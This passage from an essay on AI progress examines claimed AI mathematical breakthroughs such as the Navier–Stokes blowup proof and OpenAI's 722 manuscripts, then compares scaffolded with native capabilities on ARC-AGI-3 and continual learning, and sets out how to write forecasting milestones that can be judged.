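Both accounts could be accurate, because "helped discover" covers anything from proposing the central idea to analysing data for people who already had it. But if the group's findings were in the prompt, they can't count as Claude's discovery. A complete record of the conversations would help settle this by showing what Claude proposed before the group supplied the same information. Until outsiders can check one, the enzyme system is poor evidence of autonomous discovery, even if the biology is correct.

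### What OpenAI claimed about Navier–Stokes

The most important claim so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For a fluid that can't be compressed, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f

∇·u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p is the pressure, f is an outside force and Δu is the effect of viscosity, which smooths the motion. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each one.

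On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model, more capable than Astra, had proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. In OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the fluid starts at rest and a smooth force acts on it. The Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements for the prize, and two of them allow such a force. The proof therefore answers the official question but leaves open whether blowup can happen without a force.

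The solution is a vortex whose core shrinks towards a single point. Apart from a small correction, each time the core's width halves, its length also halves and its speed doubles (Lei and Ren, 2026, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*). The core's volume falls to an eighth while the square of its speed quadruples, so its energy halves. The speed can therefore grow without limit while the energy stays finite.

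The vortex alone doesn't solve the equations with a smooth force, because it leaves an error that also grows without limit. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explain how rapid oscillations cancel this error. A cosine wave averages to zero, but its square averages to one half, so oscillating pulses can transport momentum without changing the average flow. The pulses are chosen so that this transport cancels the error. They create smaller errors, which further corrections reduce. What remains is smooth enough to serve as the outside force f.

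### How people and agents divided the work

OpenAI began work on September 1 after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. It gave groups of agents all the open Millennium problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents then spent about 50 hours on one of the easier problems and found a blowup with no outside force in the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

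The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target. They moved agents from other problems, gave them the Euler result, encouraged different approaches and used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. It reached a proof 88 hours after the first agents started, and Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

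According to this account, the agents found the mathematical argument, but people chose the problem, allocated the computing power and redirected the search midway. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) likewise notes that the paper acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models worked together.

The rumours concerned Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who had used AI to prove blowup in the Euler equations with an outside force. They had checked their proof in Lean by mid-August. But according to Scientific American, the written version was barely readable, so they were working through it step by step before publishing. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts the pair kept in Codex.

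OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen the work. At first it said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, OpenAI later said an internal investigation had found that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training. No outside investigation has confirmed this. Even if OpenAI is right, the rumours gave it a reason to think the problem was within reach, though the pair had not solved Navier–Stokes.

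### Whether the Navier–Stokes proof is correct

The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the theorem from the first day, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). But Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who had worked on the AlphaEvolve study, told NPR that the 166-page paper was "not written for humans" (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

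A Lean proof of a theorem doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked Astra to translate into Lean a proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof they supplied factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. Astra used the correct factorization and returned a valid Lean proof, so Lean never checked the argument they had supplied.

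Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between OpenAI's written proof and its Lean code. At one step, the paper bounds a solution and its first m derivatives by using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean version needs m + 5. The functions are smooth, so the extra derivative may do no harm, but it shows that the two arguments differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

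The best support for the written argument comes from Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University. They rebuilt it in two papers totaling more than 280 pages, simplifying some steps and adding a clearer model of the vortex's core. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematical contribution of their own. The papers are preprints and still need review, but they show that specialists can follow and explain the proof.

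Clay said on September 11 that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be unhurried. Its rules require that a solution has been in print for two years and is generally accepted. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

On November 20 Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming blowup with no outside force. A key step depends on a numerical data file they had not released, so outsiders could not yet fully check that step.

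### The 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to computing problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released the results OpenAI judged significant.

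If each family answered one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about 9 percent of the problems it attempted. The true success rate could be quite different, because some results are partial and OpenAI left out those it considered minor. Reporting the number of attempts is an improvement on the August announcement. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants OpenAI to publish the failed problems too, which would show what kinds of question the model can't answer.

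It is also unclear who chose all the questions. Several mathematicians suggested that the model had posed some of them itself, because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of questions that were so specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer a question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). It has not published the prompts, which would show whether the model posed the questions. If the model did, it performed a step that people performed in the other cases.

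OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. It also revised 14 others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction that the other two relied on. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to OpenAI, an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

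About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. Sutherland expects most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thinks some contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. He found only seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

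Even specialists can find these papers hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. However, Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before.

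Three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish an error rate of 0.4 percent, because nobody has read most of the manuscripts closely. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians on the release, but the group has not endorsed the results. Results with Lean proofs are probably true if the formal statements match the problems, but the others are still unverified.

### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

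On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is half of another Millennium problem, which also requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles.

Five outside physicists confirmed on November 10 that the formal statement, in about a million lines of Lean, matched the problem. They said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not released, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. The proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, calls the result a "very important milestone" but thinks the second part is probably far off.

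On November 20 Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how irregularly prime numbers can be spaced. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, and Claude then supplied key steps, including some in areas where Alpöge was not yet an expert.

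The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. On November 21 the organisation that develops Lean and a group that supports its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof. The published certification is better evidence than the later Hindustan Times article, which says nobody outside the team had reported checking the statement. James Maynard of the University of Oxford put the chance that the proof is correct at 98 or 99 percent.

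If it is, it also confirms one of the claims in OpenAI's October release, that the zeta function, whose zeros determine how the primes are distributed, has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the relevant zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, so the claim would be true even if OpenAI's argument for it were flawed.

### The cases compared

| Case | What AI did | What people did | Who checked it | Standing in December 2026 |
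|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's matrix method | Searched for and found the method | Chose the problem and wrote the scoring program | Anyone can, with algebra | Confirmed |
| Erdős claims, October 2025 | Found published answers | Wrongly announced them as new | Bloom | Rejected as discoveries |
| Erdős problem 728 | Found the proof and put it into Lean | Chose the problem and gave feedback | Lean, and Tao on novelty | Accepted as new |
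| Nanobodies | Planned the design process and proposed mutations | Set the goal and ran the experiments | *Nature*'s reviewers | Published, with the team's own laboratory tests |
| Enzyme system | Helped, to a disputed extent | Studied the system for four years, by the Copenhagen group's account | No independent check of Claude's part | Credit disputed |
| Navier–Stokes with a force | Found the argument and put it into Lean | Chose the problem and redirected the search | Lean, plus Lei and Ren on the written argument | Theorem widely believed; Clay's review unfinished |
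| The 722 manuscripts | Found the arguments, and may have posed some questions | Selected what to publish | Lean, for about 42 percent of main results | Three withdrawn, 14 revised at first, many unchecked |
| Yang–Mills existence | Found the proof | Had developed the techniques it builds on | Lean, and five physicists on the statement | Accepted by the committee; written proof unpublished |
| Riemann hypothesis | Supplied key steps | Chose the problem and the approach | Lean, and two Lean organisations | Certified, but not yet explained |

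Choosing the question is the step that people most often still do themselves. They did so in every case where the record is clear, though some of the 722 manuscripts may be the first large exception. Finding the argument was once the hardest step to hand over to AI, but AI did most or all of it in several of the mathematical cases. People still do most of the explaining of why a result is true, and for the Riemann hypothesis this has barely begun.

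## Native capabilities and scaffolded workarounds

About 10,000 agents working at once produced the Navier–Stokes proof, while staff used software to pass useful ideas between groups. Nobody has shown that one copy of the model could have found the proof alone. A forecaster who was waiting for "a model that solves a Millennium problem" must therefore decide whether to credit the model or the combination of agents, staff and software. The same question comes up whenever a model relies on a scaffold for tools, notes, memory or repeated attempts.

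Repeated attempts can raise a system's success rate without improving the underlying model. If a model solves a certain kind of problem one time in five, and a program can recognise a correct answer, then a system that makes ten independent attempts will succeed 89 percent of the time. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a more elaborate method, the refinement loop, in which a program keeps revising its answer to one task in response to feedback. It calls these loops the defining theme of the year's work on the ARC puzzles.

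Some people would count a milestone as reached only if the model has the ability natively, meaning without a scaffold built to supply it. Others would judge the whole system by its results.

### The case for counting only native ability

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strength in one area makes up for a weakness in another. Their main example is a huge context window used in place of long-term memory. A programmer can load an entire codebase into the window, but this takes a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention, and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

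Another example is a search tool that stands in for recall. A model that looks facts up makes fewer false statements, but the tool hides that the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training and that it has no growing record of its own experience. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth of capability will misjudge when AGI will arrive.

For this reason they disable external tools in some of their tests, including arithmetic, which a model with a calculator could pass even if it couldn't do arithmetic itself. But they would accept a module added to the original model as long-term memory, such as a LoRA adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience. They apparently object to a system that rereads a record of its experience without being changed by it.

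### Context or weights

In a June 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that lasting learning has to go into the weights, partly because context takes up more memory as experience grows. In Llama 3 70B, a context of 1 million tokens needs more than twice as much memory as the model's weights, and pooling sessions of that length from 10,000 users would take 3.2 petabytes. Training the same lessons into the existing weights would not make the model larger.

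Patel also argues that compression helps a learner generalize. He mentions savants who can recall random tables of numbers years later, and claims that the volume of detail cripples their understanding of abstractions and metaphors. This is weak evidence, because a few unusual people can't show that exact recall causes the difficulty. A language model also already has plenty of abstractions in its weights before it reads its context. His broader point is more convincing, because someone who has processed a thousand invoices benefits more from a sense of which ones look wrong than from a transcript of them all.

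A system can compress its experience in text too, since a one-page summary of a month's work is much shorter than the full record. The disagreement is then about how much of a skill people or models can write down. The newsletter Pathways AI cites research on tacit knowledge, which generally finds that even structured interviews with experts fail to extract most of it. It still expects note-based systems to achieve a lot. By 2028, groups of agents might store and retrieve gigabytes of knowledge but still lag at writing, negotiation and product design.

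Giving each user a model that learns in its weights would be inefficient, as Patel acknowledged on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026. A provider normally uses one set of weights to answer many users at once, so they share the hardware. A personal copy would serve only one user, which Patel says could make it more than a hundred times less efficient. A large company with many employees and agents could run its own version efficiently, but individual users might keep relying on context even after developers learn to update weights safely.

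### The case for judging the whole system

In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, a reply to Patel, Nathan Lambert objects to measuring AI against human workers. He compares the AI industry to aviation, where engineers gave up trying to build a bird and set out to turn the Wright brothers' plane into a 737. He thinks language models reason and systems built on them will learn continually, both in different ways from people. He considers existing systems AGI and says AGI does not have to be a drop-in replacement for an employee.

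The comparison between planes and birds shows that a machine need not copy nature's method. Patel doubts that notes and context can produce the same results as an employee's learning, and the comparison doesn't show that they can, since planes carry far more than birds but still can't do everything birds do. Lambert also offers little direct evidence. He found that ChatGPT's memory had become much better for him, and predicted that within 18 months more powerful models would make this "start to appear magical".

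His position is more persuasive from an employer's point of view. A firm that pays for correct tax returns has little reason to care whether the system stores information about the firm's accounts in its weights or in a text file. People use notes too, and nobody says a doctor who consults a patient's file has failed to remember the patient. But the doctor has also learned from earlier patients and would still know medicine without the files.

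Longer contexts could reduce the need for notes. In an essay on long-context inference, Epoch AI says that context lengths have been growing thirtyfold a year and that models are getting much better at using them. A year of heavy chat with an assistant is about 6.7 million tokens, so a 1-million-token window would reach that size in less than two years even if it only tripled annually. But Gemini 3's 1-million-token window is half the size of the older Gemini 1.5 Pro's, so the largest windows have not kept growing at that rate. Epoch AI also cautions that very long contexts could be too slow or expensive without better hardware and algorithms.

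A model must also be able to ignore stored information that is irrelevant. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes giving two models an irrelevant note about an apple. Claude ignored it, but Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. The scaffold was the same, so the difference came from the models. Using notes well is therefore partly a native ability, and newer models may get more out of an old scaffold. The essay predicts that better use of notes and long contexts will make note-based learning "quite useful" during 2026 and 2027. Both this account of Claude and a less favorable one from Pathways AI are personal impressions. Pathways AI says Claude's memory system routinely adds irrelevant remarks, such as how a question about fruit flies relates to the user's job search.

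### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC-AGI-3 offers better evidence because ARC Prize tested the same model, Astra, with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's context management, which also kept Astra's hidden reasoning and summarised long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
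| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness mattered more than the reasoning setting. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter beat its best Standard score by 34 points. ARC Prize found that, across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.66 times faster and used 49 percent fewer tokens.

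OpenAI had investigated a similar gap in July, before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the oldest messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

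ARC Prize did not report separate results for the two changes, so it is less clear which helped Astra more. If the "none" setting produces no hidden reasoning, preserving reasoning can't explain the rise from 35.2 to 96.7 percent, and a fuller record of earlier moves would have to explain most of it.

The Standard score of 62.7 percent is the right score for comparing models from different companies, because every model plays under the same minimal conditions. It also reflects how well Astra selects what to write down. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with the Standard harness, and TNW says the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent. Some coverage, including TNW's own, had compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 percent instead.

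The Provider Adapter score of 99.9 percent is a better guide to what customers can get, since any developer can use the same features. It is also fairer for comparing Astra with people in one respect, because people remember their own reasoning between moves. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, said on OpenAI's launch page that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity" on the benchmark. He cited its efficiency on 96 percent of levels, a figure from the Provider Adapter runs. Results from another setup, in which Astra could write and run code, are less comparable with human results because the human testers had no such tools.

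Neither score measures the model alone. Even the Standard harness lets Astra keep notes. OpenAI trains its models with their private reasoning left in the conversation, so deleting it removes something they have learned to rely on. ARC Prize accepts that the Standard conditions are demanding, but believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under them. Its testing policy is to report the two results separately and name the harness used for each.

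### Telling a general ability from a patch

The first thing to check is whether somebody built the scaffold for the task. Noqta reports that Chollet would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general settings that every customer can use. By this standard, OpenAI's context management is acceptable. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent to clearing every level with Nvidia's harness, but that harness needs closer inspection before anyone credits the model.

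Testers should then move the scaffold to a new domain without changing it. The Decoder reports that with the same hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one game and zero on an unfamiliar one. If engineers must write new strategies for every domain, they are supplying some of the intelligence. ARC Prize excludes such harnesses from its official results for this reason.

Another sign is how quickly the cost of running the system grows with experience. Suppose each task adds 10,000 tokens to a record that the model rereads in full. The model then has to read 1 million tokens for the hundredth task and about 50 million for all hundred. If it read a summary capped at 10,000 tokens instead, the total would be at most 1 million. Providers can save some of this work by reusing earlier computation, but a system that costs more to run with each task is a poor substitute for an employee,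 who usually gets faster with experience.

Finally, testers can remove the scaffold and see how much of the improvement remains. Comparing the two harnesses partly does this. At maximum effort, Astra kept nearly two thirds of its score without OpenAI's context management, while GPT-5.6 Sol kept about a third. Astra, the newer model, seems to depend less on the scaffold, though the two models were tested on different sets of games and Astra's score with context management was close to the maximum. This test matters more to someone trying to find out what the model has learned than to an employer, who can leave the scaffold in place.

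### Four tests of one memory system

ACE, the playbook system that Asawa and colleagues tested, passes the first test because its method of adding, keeping or dropping written lessons isn't specific to one benchmark. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* applies it to tasks ranging from answering financial questions to taking actions in a web app.

The method helped in a new domain, but the gains did not last. In the paper's sequence of tool use, finance and biology, Qwen3-8B carried its playbook from each stage to the next. Its accuracy on the financial questions rose during the finance stage and fell as soon as the biology stage began. New entries may have displaced the useful ones, or the model may have had trouble picking out the relevant advice.

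ACE did better when an agent kept working in one environment, where its earlier actions changed the conditions for later ones. It outperformed the unaided model on task sequences of every length, although success still declined as the sequences grew longer. A playbook may therefore suit a steady job better than a job whose subject keeps changing.

In tests by Asawa and colleagues, a full run of ACE with GPT-5.4 cost over three times as much as a run with plain context and gained less. These totals don't show how the cost per task changes with experience. Testers would need to compare the cost of the first tasks with that of the last.

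ACE never changes the model's weights, so even without an experiment, it is clear that deleting the playbook returns the model to its original ability. ACE is a general tool, not a patch for one benchmark, but any learning belongs to the system rather than the model. A stronger model might use the same playbook better than Qwen3-8B did. For now, an employer would probably do better with plain context than with ACE on jobs short enough to fit in the context window.

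### Why the answer depends on the purpose

Someone forecasting AI's economic impact should judge whole systems, since those are what employers use. The system must do the job reliably at an acceptable price, including the wages of anyone who maintains the scaffold. Looking only at minimal setups can make useful AI seem further away than it is. When GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 7.8 percent, ChatGPT and Codex already used the settings that nearly tripled its score on the public games.

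A claim that AI lacks some basic principle is about the model itself. Sutskever thinks that models generalize poorly, and Sutton wants networks that keep learning from the results of their actions. Giving a model a better notebook would not refute either of them, even if it made the model much more useful.

Patel makes both kinds of claim when he says that businesses struggle to get humanlike work from language models and that a model can't accumulate new skills by passing itself notes. A system that used notes to master a job over six months would count against both claims, but it would not show that models had become more sample-efficient in training.

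A successful workaround should therefore affect a forecast differently than native learning would. In the earlier worked example, the arrival of a missing ability raised the chance of transformative AI from 23 to 48 percent. A scaffold that achieves the same results is mainly evidence that the native ability is less necessary than people thought. If the chance that the ability is necessary falls from 60 to 20 percent and the other numbers stay the same, the forecast rises only to 28 percent. It would rise more if the scaffold also sped up other progress.

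Developers may eventually turn what a scaffold provides into a native ability. Patel imagines that by the end of 2027 an AI could work beside someone for a week, keeping everything it learned in context. If the person approved of the work, the developer would train the base model to respond as the copy with that context would, which would move the lessons into the weights. Testers could then delete the week's context, give the model similar work and see whether it still did better than before the training.

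## Writing a milestone that can be judged

A test of what a model has kept needs a pass mark, and most predictions about missing abilities don't have one. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic as predicting that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The year is almost over, and well-informed people could still disagree about whether he was right, because he didn't say what would count as solved or whom it had to satisfy. His prediction that robotics would start working "much, much faster than people expect" is just as hard to score, since people expect different things.

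"Solved" also suggests that the problem will go away at a particular moment. Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, isn't sure that AI will have such moments. In his own large software projects, a clever idea sometimes makes everything simple, but at other times he works until nothing is left to do and then wonders whether he has really overcome the difficulty. Patel, in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, likewise expects a "broken early version" of continual learning long before a complete one.

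### Was Douglas right?

The best case for yes starts with products: ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all carry information from one session to the next, and Cursor retrains its coding agent on users' reactions about every five hours. In November 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина* described Anthropic research in which Claude reviews its records while idle. Claude had noted the wrong location for a building in the game Pokémon Red and kept wandering around looking for it. While idle, it compared its notes with the full record of the game and found the mistake.

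In a larger test, Claude spent 128 idle periods turning 350,000 internal company documents into a wiki, and its accuracy on 25 hard questions rose from 13 to 48 percent. On documents about company mergers, a knowledge base built the same way gave 87 percent accuracy, against 73 percent for ordinary search. Anyone arguing that the milestone has been met can add that Douglas never promised learning as good as a person's.

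But the test had only 25 questions, and Claude still got more than half of them wrong. Answering questions about documents is also closer to remembering than to getting better at a job. Anthropic acknowledges that the idle reviews take a lot of computing power and that too much stored information can overload later sessions.

The argument for answering no rests on what users still find missing. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, Patel still treats continual learning as yet to come. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, from the same month, finds that agents struggle to learn users' preferences over time or to take lessons from rare events. It describes an ideal agent as one that remembers a task from 200 days ago and avoids repeating what went wrong. The best system in *Continual Learning Exam* finished fewer than a quarter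 of the exam's sequences of linked assignments.

Part of the disagreement is about what "continual learning" means. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative defines it as a model updating its behavior as it encounters new observations, without retraining from scratch. An assistant with good notes arguably does this. Lawfare, a legal and security publication, defines it as a model's capacity to update its encoded information after its initial training. Notes kept outside the model probably don't meet that definition.

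If "solved" means that AI learns a job about as well as a person does, the answer is no, because nobody has published a result that shows this. If it means that a general product keeps useful lessons between sessions, yes is a reasonable answer. Wording like this would have settled the matter:

*By December 31, 2026, customers can buy a general-purpose AI system that, after a month of ordinary feedback in one workplace, does new tasks there as well as a person who has had the same month. An outside group has shown this for three kinds of office work. If no such result exists by then, the answer is no.*

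Douglas may have had an easier standard in mind, but he could have written that one down just as precisely.

### A checklist

A usable milestone has to fix at least eight things. The examples come from the trial described below.

| What to fix | Example | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Task and domain | Editing interviews for an online channel | People count a success in coding as a success in office work |
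| Human baseline | Professional editors new to the channel | "Human level" could mean an amateur or the best in the field |
| Help and data | The same briefing and feedback for people and AI | The developer's engineers do the adapting |
| Cost | No more than an editor's pay | A system too expensive to use passes |
| Reliability | Serious errors in at most 2 percent of edits | One good demonstration is enough |
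| Protection against training on the test | New recordings from channels the developer can't identify | Practice on the same material looks like learning |
| Judge | A named group with no stake in the result | The developer grades its own product |
| Date | Results by December 31, 2032 | A forecaster can always ask for more time |

The wording should also say whether a scaffold may supply the ability, and what happens if nobody runs the test.

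### Patel's video editor as a trial

Patel illustrated his 2032 forecast for learning on the job with an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, his channel and its audience as well as a human editor would. Understanding is the hard part to judge, so a trial has to look for evidence of it in the editor's work. The numbers below are suggestions.

Twenty interview channels each take on a professional editor and an AI editor for six months. Both are new to the channel and start with the same written briefing. Each week both edit that week's recording, and the channel's owner spends 30 minutes giving feedback to each. The AI is a product anyone can buy, and its developer doesn't know which channels are taking part. The AI's total cost, including pay for anyone who sets it up or maintains it, can't exceed the human editor's pay. Halfway through, each owner privately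 changes two preferences, such as no longer wanting a joke at the start. An editor can't learn the new preferences from the channel's old videos.

At the end, four editors work on ten new recordings from each channel:

- the person with six months' experience
- another professional who has only read the briefing
- the AI with six months' experience
- the same version of the AI with its history erased.

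For each recording, the owner and two regular viewers compare the edits in pairs without knowing who made them, and the majority decides. This gives 200 decisions for each pair of editors.

To pass, the experienced AI must win at least 94 of its 200 comparisons with the experienced people. An AI that was exactly as good as they were would do this roughly four times out of five, while one that raters truly preferred only 40 percent of the time would do it about 3 percent of the time. The AI must also win at least 120 of 200 comparisons with its own erased copy. If experience made no difference, this would happen less than 1 percent of the time. These odds assume the comparisons are independent, but verdicts from the same owner tend to be correlated, so a careful trial would need more channels.

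Including newcomers checks whether the trial can detect learning. If the experienced people win fewer than 120 of 200 against newcomers, the organizers should declare no result, because six months on these channels taught those people little that raters could see, and the trial can't show whether an AI would have learned it.

At an assumed $5,000 a month each, twenty editors would cost $600,000 for six months, which is affordable for a large AI company or a research funder. A bigger problem is that developers may replace the AI with a newer model before the trial ends. The trial can allow upgrades that every customer gets, because the erased copy gets them too and the two copies still differ only in their history. Results must be out by the end of 2032, so the trial has to start by about the spring of that year. If nobody runs one, the question should be annulled, because resolving it as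 "no" would penalize forecasters for a lack of funding.

### Passing without the ability, and failing despite it

An AI could pass this trial without learning in the way Patel has in mind. Thirty minutes of feedback a week for 26 weeks, at 150 words a minute, comes to 117,000 words, or about 156,000 tokens. That fits easily into a context window of 1 million tokens, so the AI could reread every comment before each edit. An employer would be satisfied with this, but a pass would not show whether the model itself had changed.

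A dozen rules might also be enough to describe an owner's taste. To test this, the organizers could ask each experienced human editor to write down everything a successor should know, then give the notes to another erased copy of the AI. If that copy did as well as the experienced AI, a page of instructions would have helped as much as the AI's six months of experience.

An AI that does learn could also fail. It might know exactly which cut the owner wants but be unable to operate the editing software reliably. Letting it write instructions for a person to carry out would separate failure to learn from failure to use the software. Raters might recognize the AI's edits from some harmless habit and mark them down, so the organizers should ask them afterwards to guess which edits were the AI's. The cost limit could exclude a system that learns well but is expensive. The expense would matter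 to employers, but it is weak evidence about whether the ability exists.

Even a clear pass would cover only one job, while Patel's forecast is about any white-collar work. A stronger test would use several jobs, drawn at random from a long list after developers had released their systems.

### Published attempts

Newman proposed a set of milestones in 2023. He wanted them to be clear, to address the real question rather than a substitute, and to be hard to meet without the intended ability. As a counterexample, he gave a 1984 book credited to a program called Racter. The book was mostly nonsense, and a publisher probably wouldn't have wanted it from a human author, but it would have met a milestone for the first published book by an AI.

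One of Newman's proposals was that AI should resolve a given share of the open requests for fixes and features in free software projects, with the projects' maintainers accepting the changes. Resolved requests are easy to count and have real value. But he noted that once AI can handle the easy requests, somebody will use it to clear them, leaving the ones it can't do, so the score could fall while the ability improved. He also suggested watching an AI collaborate with people on a project for months, but thought it would be impractical to repeat such a test for every model.

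In her 2026 predictions on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra named two tasks in each of five fields, one that AI would probably manage by the end of the year and a harder one that it probably wouldn't. She was about 80 percent confident in each prediction. For example, she predicted that AI could organize a birthday party for about 20 children but not a wedding for 100 guests. Each pair shows roughly where she thinks the limit is, and ten predictions test her judgment better than one would.

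Of her tasks, the closest to learning on the job is winning at the game Slay the Spire 2 about as often as a top player. The AI can't have trained on guides to the game and must use a general-purpose scaffold. It gets time to learn "just as the human would", but she doesn't say how much. Where a task is too expensive to test, she will rely on the judgment of friends who know AI well, which is honest but gives outsiders no way to check the result. One of her harder tasks is to write, "from scratch", a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal could publish. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof arguably meets this, but staff chose the problem, so the answer depends on whether "from scratch" includes choosing the problem.

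In *Self-sufficient AI*, an essay on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) also proposes a much broader milestone, a population of AI systems that could maintain itself and keep growing if every human died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. She complains that people read phrases like "virtually all" cognitive tasks in very different ways. Her milestone is vivid and hard to reinterpret as something weaker, but nobody can test it by removing the humans. She expects a period in which people still do a few tasks and nobody knows how replaceable they are. In a later post there, she adds that AI could reach "adequacy" at AI research unnoticed, because no company would hand over its research to AI that could only just manage it.

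Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet play money, has several questions about continual learning. The most precise is *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* (LMArena ranks models by users' votes). The question requires a publicly available version of a leading model that updates its weights automatically during or after sessions and builds on earlier updates. Notes and long contexts don't count.

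The person who wrote the question had to revise it within weeks. He discovered that Google already let customers train a LoRA adapter for Gemini 2.5, which he didn't think should count, although he wasn't sure where to draw the line. He then ruled out training that a user starts manually and adapters that start afresh each time. The wording still doesn't clearly cover Cursor's agent, whose weights change less often than after each session but much more often than in the weekly training that the question excludes. It also leaves unclear whether a model retrained by another company is still a "version" of the original.

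A second question, Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?*, reuses the text of the first, including its deadline of January 1, 2028. A product launched in mid-2027 would meet that deadline but miss the one in the title.

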